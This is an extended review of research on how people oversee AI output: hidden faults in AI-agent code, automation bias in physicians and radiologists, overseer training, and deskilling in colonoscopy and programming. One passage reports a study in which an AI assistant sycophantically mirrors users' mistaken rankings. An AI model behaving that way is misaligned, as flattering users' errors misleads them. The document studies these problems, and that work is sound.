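People have to know where to look to find a hidden fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. They moved on from each task when the code had passed a set of automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the checks did not reveal. Participants failed to fix the hidden fault in 43 of 71 cases, even though the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

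One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but a participant who thought to enter a charge and an equal refund could find it in seconds, because the balance should then be zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 cases, the extra checking was only generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

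Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference is limited evidence for giving people more checking time, because anyone who finds a fault then has to repair the code and test it again, which accounts for some of the extra minutes. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so they probably would not have used an extra five minutes.

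More skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden faults. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no significant association with success. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows a similar pattern. When a simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists did better, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

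Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They had resolved 27.8% of the hidden faults before this feedback and resolved 51.4% afterwards. They made extra checks in about 92% of cases both before and after the feedback, but afterwards they recognised the faults more often when they checked.

Short feedback may therefore have achieved what more checking alone would not. But Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that went without feedback, so practice with the tasks or suspicion could also explain the improvement. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap". Suspicion may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but one of 11 when one sound piece of code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people,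 so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

### An extra hour of checking or of learning

More checking time should help overseers who would recognise a fault if they reached it. But they still need to know which test to run, and extra time does little for those who are already satisfied with the output or who defer to the AI despite seeing evidence that it is wrong. How much an organisation gains from an extra hour therefore depends on whether its overseers lack time, knowledge of what to test, or willingness to challenge the AI.

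In a simple model of how checking and learning interact, the detection rate equals the share of faults that overseers examine properly multiplied by the share of those they recognise. A referee who examines 50% of faults and recognises 60% of those has a detection rate of 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If an extra hour of checking each week raised the share examined to 60%, the detection rate would be 36%. If an hour of learning instead raised the share recognised to 70%, the rate would be almost the same, at 35%.

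Now suppose the referee already examines 90% of the faults, for a detection rate of 54%. The hour of checking could raise that to 60% at most, while the hour of learning would raise it to 63%. Once the referee examines everything, further checking time adds nothing. But in a badly overloaded office, staff may never reach most of the faults they have learned to recognise. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out deference like the Greek teachers'. Including it would require another term for the share of recognised faults that people correct.

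No published study appears to compare an extra hour of checking with an extra hour of learning. Dissanayake and colleagues come closest, but they did not assign anyone additional checking time. In a fair test, researchers would randomly give some overseers an extra hour a week to check live outputs, and others the same hour to practise on outputs with known faults. They would then count how many planted errors each group caught and how many sound outputs it wrongly rejected.

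The test would also have to run for months, because a one-week trial would miss most of the benefit of learning. An extra hour of checking helps only with the outputs checked in that hour, but what an overseer learns in an hour can help with every later output, as long as they remember it and the tool keeps failing in the same way.

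## Whether training makes people better at catching AI errors

An hour of learning is worth taking from other work only if it helps staff catch a larger share of AI errors. Premise 2, that people gain the knowledge to catch errors by practising, implies that it does. Researchers can test this by training some people but not others and giving both groups faulty AI output. Few have done so, and the results vary with the content of the training.

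"Training" can mean at least three kinds of learning. In instruction about AI, a teacher explains how the systems work, where they fail and how to question them. In supervised practice with known failures, people work on outputs with faults the trainer already knows about, and the trainer tells them what they missed. In free experiment, people try the system on cases they choose themselves, and nobody marks the result. A Nevada referee might attend a talk on language models, check 20 old drafts, five of them faulty, or spend an afternoon giving the tool unusual transcripts to see what it produces.

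An office can schedule the talk or the marked drafts as a compulsory course, so the case for slack depends mostly on free experiment.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had already completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The entry criteria on DecenTrialz, a site that lists clinical trials, also required hands-on practice.

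Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A random half saw error-free recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The scoring scheme in the registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

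Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first choice of diagnosis, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

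Twenty hours of training therefore did not protect the physicians from faulty advice. Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but the lack of sound advice on some cases could also have contributed. The comparison group had sound advice on every case, while a physician who recognised a planted error had to reach the diagnosis without that help. That physician could have scored below the comparison group without being misled.

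The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. The benefit of training is the difference between two losses:

benefit = (U₀ − U₁) − (T₀ − T₁)

Qazi and colleagues found that trained physicians scored 14 points lower on average when the AI's advice contained planted errors than when it was error-free. They did not measure this drop in untrained physicians, so their result does not show whether the course helped. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course reduced the loss by 11 points. It made no difference if they would have lost 14, and it did harm if they would have lost only 10. A 2026 trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, does not include an untrained group either, because all 72 of its physicians had AI training.

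Qazi's group had earlier tested whether trained physicians diagnose better with AI than without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for the 58 trained physicians who completed the study. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed.

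Physicians got almost no benefit from AI in an American trial without such a course. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly chosen half of the physicians access to a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the difference was not statistically significant.

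The larger gain in Pakistan may not be due to the training. The two groups scored about the same with AI (71% in Pakistan and 76% in the other trial) but very differently without it (43% and 74%), so the Pakistani physicians had much more room to improve. They also had 75 minutes instead of 60, and the trials took place in different health systems. Only a trial that randomly assigned the course could separate its effect from these differences.

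### Comparisons with untrained people

The clearest classroom comparison is in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models work and fail. They practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, then judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did pupils who had not attended. For half the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information and was likely to produce a poor answer.

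Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils. When they accepted one, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, and untrained pupils 27.9%. Trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their own final answers were modestly better. The workshop had not used the science problems, so the pupils had applied a general habit of questioning to new material.

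Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The analysis covered 116 pupils and left out 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. The results are still encouraging, especially since the instruction took only two hours, but poor answers to underspecified school questions are very different from a confident error in a legal ruling.

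In another experiment, people who received instruction did worse. MIT Sloan describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants wrote a recommendation based on interviews and financial data. The researchers had chosen a task that the AI was likely to get wrong. Compared with consultants who had no AI, those with GPT-4 scored 13 percentage points lower for correctness, and those who also received an overview of how to use it scored 24 points lower. Dell'Acqua said that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

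The overview may have taught consultants to get more out of the tool without teaching them when to doubt it. Other studies also suggest that instruction can raise trust in AI. After the AI course for physicians in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, nearly three times as many participants as before believed that AI, when used well, was more than 80% accurate in diagnosis and treatment planning. That belief may be justified, but it could make an overseer less inclined to check the AI's work.

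In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people used an automated aid to search sonar images for underwater mines. Telling them how the aid tended to go wrong raised their trust in it overall, but did not make that trust match the aid's actual reliability.

AI literacy scores are a poor substitute for testing people on faulty output. Participants who took the role-playing tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) scored higher on overall literacy than a comparison group (55.2 against 51.4), but the groups did not differ significantly on the items about recognising AI persuasion or detecting AI. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. An organisation that surveys its staff after a course may learn little about how often they catch AI errors.

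Training can also improve the AI's advice without making people much better at rejecting its errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items for a survival task, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to mirror the user's own mistaken ranking, a form of sycophancy. It did so less after users were trained in prompting, but errors in the conversation still carried over into its advice. All participants received some form of training, so this experiment has no untrained group either.

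Researchers have also tried teaching people about one particular AI system. The method in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) finds types of cases where the AI does better or worse than people, describes them in plain language and teaches them to users before they start. On a task with images of roads, people who received this onboarding were 5.4% more accurate than people who used the AI without it. The onboarding made no difference on multiple-choice questions. The paper suggests this was because the AI was already far better than the participants at those questions, and its explanations often showed when it was uncertain.

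These studies measured different outcomes, and most did not count how many planted errors people caught. They give little reason to expect a general course to reliably raise the detection rate. Instruction seems most useful when it teaches people how to recognise poor output and lets them practise, which makes it similar to supervised practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students that combines a lecture with practice on a chatbot, but notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

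### Meeting failures during training

Supervised practice with known failures has a longer history in research on industrial control rooms. In the 2000s, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology asked engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against gauges, but they had to click on each gauge to see its reading, which vanished after ten seconds. This let the researchers record which gauges each student had checked.

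Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this simulation to test whether seeing the aid make mistakes in training makes operators more careful. Operators who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had not, but the training did not eliminate the problem. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that 21% of participants in the 2008 experiment followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, and that these were generally people who had not checked it properly.

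In a companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared being warned about an aid's failures with experiencing them. They told all participants that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the participants, the aid then did not respond to two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

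In the test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of those who had only heard the warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised. When the aid failed to report another fault later in the session, 22.2% of the first group and 18.2% of the second missed it. By then, everyone had experienced a failure, and the first group seems to have learned from that one failure most of what the second group had learned in training.

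The benefit did not extend to a different type of failure. At the end of the test, the aid reported a fault but diagnosed it wrongly, and 74% of participants followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function the automation performs. By the same reasoning, a referee who has practised spotting wrong citations may be no better at noticing that a draft leaves out a witness's evidence. The analysis covered only 23 people, but the gap at the first silent fault was statistically significant.

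Manzey and colleagues' second experiment used a larger group of 88 students, half of whom saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen one before followed it (about 20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

The experiment also shows why a rule to "check everything" may not be enough. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five could not correctly recall the readings, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In their first experiment, students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it had spent only their usual time.

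An overseer whose AI tool is nearly always right will see few failures in ordinary work and may not recognise those that occur. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues deliberately recreated the experience of using a reliable tool. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility, before the simulated AI gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the next 40 images. In training, a trainer can plant failures and provide the corrections.

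This evidence seems to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman. It concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and occurs in experts as well as beginners. But training can reduce a bias without preventing it. A fall from 20% to 4.5% would be a valuable result of learning time, even though some people still followed the wrong advice.

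### How long the gains last

The control-room experiments give mixed evidence on whether the benefit lasts even for a few hours. Manzey and colleagues found that students' trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students did not check less as their trust returned. Over four half-hour blocks, they checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had not experienced a failure.

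The number of students who made the final error is weaker evidence that an early failure has a lasting benefit. Some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others saw 20. After five, none of the 22 students with an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 without one. After 20, two students with an early failure followed it, compared with three without one. Most of the overall difference therefore came from students whose early failure was still recent. The groups are too small to show whether the benefit lasted or faded.

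In a later experiment with a similar simulation, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and were tested a week later. They trained on automation that was fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses or prone to missing faults. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults relied heavily on the automation when it gave a wrong diagnosis, so training on one kind of error had not prepared them for the other.

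None of these studies followed people for months, the period that matters to an employer. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have to produce in a few hours effects that would normally take months or years to develop. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days and call for longer studies. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers seemed to lose their suspicion after a single piece of sound code, although that finding came from very few people.

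How much learning time staff need depends on how long the effect of training lasts. If half a day of practice with faulty drafts keeps a referee alert for a year, an appeals office needs half a day per referee each year. If the effect wears off after a month, the office needs monthly sessions, which take six days per referee each year. Short, frequent exposure to planted errors might then work better than an annual course, but no trial has compared the two schedules over a year.

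### A new version of the model

An overseer's knowledge can also go out of date when the vendor changes the tool. Suppose a referee learns that the drafting tool confuses misconduct with poor performance. The vendor then releases an update that fixes this but makes the tool more likely to cite repealed sections of law. The referee may keep looking hard at misconduct cases and overlook the citations, so training on the old version could even lower the detection rate.

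There appears to be no published trial in which people trained on one version of a language model and were tested on the next. Such training may not carry over, since in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, practice with one type of failure did not carry over to another even on the same device. Onboarding that teaches where a particular AI is weak would presumably need revising whenever those weaknesses change.

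General checking habits may stay useful for longer than knowledge of one tool's faults. The pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study carried their questioning over to new subjects, and some had to use different chatbots during the test because of technical problems. Subject knowledge should also remain useful, since a referee who knows when dismissal counts as misconduct can apply that knowledge to a draft from any model. An organisation could teach both on a regular timetable and add a short session on the tool's particular faults after each major update. Someone would first have to find those faults, perhaps by experimenting freely with the tool.

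### Free experiment has not had a trial

No published trial appears to have given randomly chosen staff free hours to experiment with an AI system and then measured how many errors they caught. The nearest evidence comes from research on people who already use AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong AI advice misled people with prior AI experience 32.3% of the time and people without it 40.2% of the time. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the experienced users were also less likely to switch to the AI's answer (47.1%, compared with 51.0% for the others).

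The d′ score can separate better judgement from general suspicion. By a rough calculation, the experienced users score about 0.39 and the others about 0.27. Both scores are low, and the difference is small. Experience may not be the cause of the difference, since people who choose to use AI can also differ from others in education, age or interest in technology. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, prior experience with AI agents was not significantly associated with finding hidden faults.

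Free experiment could teach staff some things that a course could not, because they can try unusual cases from their own work that an outside trainer would not think of, and follow up a suspicious output straight away. However, nobody tells them when they have missed something. A referee who tries ten odd transcripts and gets ten fluent rulings might conclude that the tool works well, even if three of the rulings are wrong. In the control-room studies, by contrast, the researchers knew where the failures were, and in the experiment with silent faults they told participants how they had done. Free experiment may work well for people who already know the subject but badly for beginners.

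A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning overseers to a course, supervised practice, free experiment or their normal work, with equal hours for the three forms of learning. Researchers would plant errors in the AI output the overseers check a week later, after three months and after the next model update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups that catch 60% and 70% of the errors, they would need about 350 planted errors per group at each test. Thirty overseers per group checking 12 planted errors each would provide 360, but the researchers would need more overseers if some were much better than others.

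## How skills fade or fail to form when AI does the work

Training can build an overseer's skills, but everyday work with AI may erode them. The second half of premise 2 is that AI tends to take away the practice people need to stay competent. Experienced staff may lose their skills, and newcomers may never develop them. These problems need separate evidence, because a study of doctors with decades of experience cannot show whether a trainee would learn the job.

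### Bainbridge's control rooms

Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers had automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to human operators, who monitored the automatic system and took over when it failed. Automation left operators with the hardest interventions but removed the routine work through which they had learned to intervene.

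Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noted that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has spent some time only watching the plant may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

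Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators develop useful knowledge of a plant only by applying it and seeing whether it works, and that they forget much of what they learn in a classroom unless practical exercises accompany it. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. An appeals office that adopts a drafting tool may be in the same position. If all its referees learned by writing rulings, their success at catching errors this year is weak evidence of how the office will do once they retire.

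When alarms go off throughout the day, operators get practice by dealing with real problems as part of their normal work. They get no such practice if the system hardly ever fails, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. By the same reasoning, overseers need more deliberate practice as their AI tools improve. However, her paper is an argument backed by examples and earlier studies, and it does not measure how quickly skills fade.

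### Detection rates in Polish colonoscopy

The most disputed evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI detection tools mark suspected growths on the video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021, then switched it on for some days and off for others. It compares 795 examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors carried out both sets. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study concerns skill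 decay rather than skill formation.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas. They found cancer in six examinations before the tool arrived and eight afterwards.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The later patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London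 suggested that a heavier workload could explain the decline. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, although they might have changed their habits.

The records did not include the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study does not make clear whether the centres had randomly assigned all the later patients to examinations without AI.

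Detection fell most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points, at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Shazia Siddique, in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, reads this as a sign that the best performers are at greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could be due to regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

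With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Either the doctors had become less careful even when they had AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In the second case, some of the fall without AI had nothing to do with skill.

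### Three years in Japan and a trial in Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matched so that the patients were similar. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI arrived continued to improve in examinations without it. The others showed no significant change.

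This does not rule out skill decay, since three more years of experience could have hidden a loss, and no comparison group of doctors worked entirely without AI. The study also left out beginners. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, *Endoscopy*, called the result reassuring but noted that it came from one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI.

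An exchange of letters in February 2026 raised a different worry about the Japanese data. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the doctors had found cancers and high-grade adenomas at higher rates without AI than with it, and suggested that the AI might distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answered that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI would probably have made little difference to finding them. The group thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation.

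Some of the percentages in this exchange may mislead. The reply's cancer rates are 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but 31 cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%. The percentages fit better as shares of all growths found, in which case AI would lower them simply by finding more small growths. The counts of high-grade adenomas were similar, at 79 without AI and 72 with it. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, though it is based on few cases.

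The newest trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors over 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors among them found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of these changes was statistically significant.

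The trial is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Its results are compatible with a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%, by a rough calculation from the confidence interval. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

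A temporary change in habit could explain both results. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI to detect polyps. People can pick up such a habit much faster than they lose knowledge, and can presumably drop it again. But an organisation that uses AI every day would still have a problem, because its overseers would never get the break in which the habit might wear off.

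van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor might search each image less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel lining. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or misleading.

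In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study generates hypotheses rather than settling them. They compare their finding with aviation, citing a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Bainbridge, however, distinguished manual skills, which depend on fine control and timing, from cognitive skills such as diagnosing a fault. A referee checking a ruling relies almost entirely on cognitive skills, so a decline in pilots' manual flying is weak evidence of whether the referee will still recognise a misapplied law.

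### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire a skill when AI is available from the start. The 52 participants regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had access to a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

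Participants who had used AI scored 50% on the quiz on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI users were also not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Participants without AI had met more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to work out the causes themselves. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so correcting them taught participants material that the quiz tested.

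Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found large differences in how people had used the chatbot.

| How participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
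| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Participants who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who left all the coding to it, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

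*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that AI had the opposite effect on learning. In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool, while the others could use only traditional sources. All then took a test without help.

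Students without access to AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly on a five-question test. Access raised this by 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations), or about a third of a question. A week later, students who had been allowed AI still scored 5.1 points higher on a new test. They had spent less of the session writing and more of it reading and searching for information.

How people used AI also mattered. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of the AI users as mainly working with AI, for example by asking it to explain concepts, and 32% as mainly having it do the work. The first group still had their gains in test scores a week later. The second group wrote better first essays than students without AI, but lost this advantage when they had to write unaided.

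The two experiments differed in what AI took over and in participants' instructions and incentives. In the programming tasks, AI could do the work that would have taught people how to use Trio. In the student experiment, it could write part of the essay, but the test covered facts and concepts, which students could learn from the reading they now had more time for. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. An employee with a queue of cases works under conditions more like the programmers'.

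Contractor and Reyes also gathered results from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Some experiments found losses, often where AI could do the practice for the learner. In one, high-school students with ordinary access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam taken without it. In another experiment, an AI tutor based on the course text raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations.

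Medical trainees may benefit as well. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of trainees who had learned with AI, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The final rate was not significantly different from the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so the doctors showed no clear learning from the AI or loss of skill. However, the three stages took about two years, and some of these doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last one.

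Whether people learn a skill depends heavily on whether they still do the part of the work that teaches it. Whether reviewing AI output is enough practice therefore depends partly on how they review it. They may learn from the output if they question it until they can explain it, but they probably learn very little if they only approve it.

### Unaided skill and the ability to oversee

Most of these studies measured how well people worked without AI, but an overseer works with it. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI could still be good at judging what the AI has marked, and a referee might forget how to structure a ruling but still notice that a draft cites the wrong section of law.

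The overall results of a person and an AI can also hide a loss of oversight. Suppose a detection tool marks a share a of all adenomas, the doctor accepts every correct mark, and the doctor finds a share h of the adenomas that the tool misses. Together they find:

combined detection = a + (1 − a)h

If an AI tool marks 80% of cases and a doctor finds half of the rest, together they find 90%. If the doctor finds only 40% of the cases the tool misses, the combined rate falls to 88%. A hospital that tracked the combined rate would see little change, although the doctor catches a fifth fewer of the tool's misses.

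None of the three colonoscopy studies reported h. Unaided detection rates are an imperfect substitute, because the growths an AI misses may be unusually hard to see. The Polish study left flat growths called sessile serrated lesions out of its detection rate. In another letter about that study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that doctors who wait for the AI's marks will miss lesions the AI does not detect. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any loss of skill could be greater for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to find. The result that matters most for oversight could therefore be worse than the published one, but nobody has measured it.

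The programming quiz comes closer to measuring oversight. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code because they thought remembering exact commands would matter less as AI writes more code. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to understand AI-written code and find its errors. But a quiz taken straight after a short task does not show how someone would review a colleague's AI-written code at work. The experiment also used a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which require less human participation.

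Other evidence suggests that subject skill helps people catch AI errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers resolved far more of the hidden faults than beginners did. The experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show what happens when one person's skill fades. If the beginners did worse because they lacked skill, newcomers who never learn the work should remain just as poor at catching errors, which would be a serious problem for oversight. It is less certain that experts lose their skill, and the colonoscopy studies suggest that any loss may be slow or reversible.

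### Practice without AI

One remedy is for people to do some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody knows about.

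Doctors have made similar proposals. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule routine work or simulations with AI switched off, and to record doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees, and Siddique suggests them for experts. None of them says how many hours would be enough, and none of the studies of colonoscopy or learning compared different amounts of practice.

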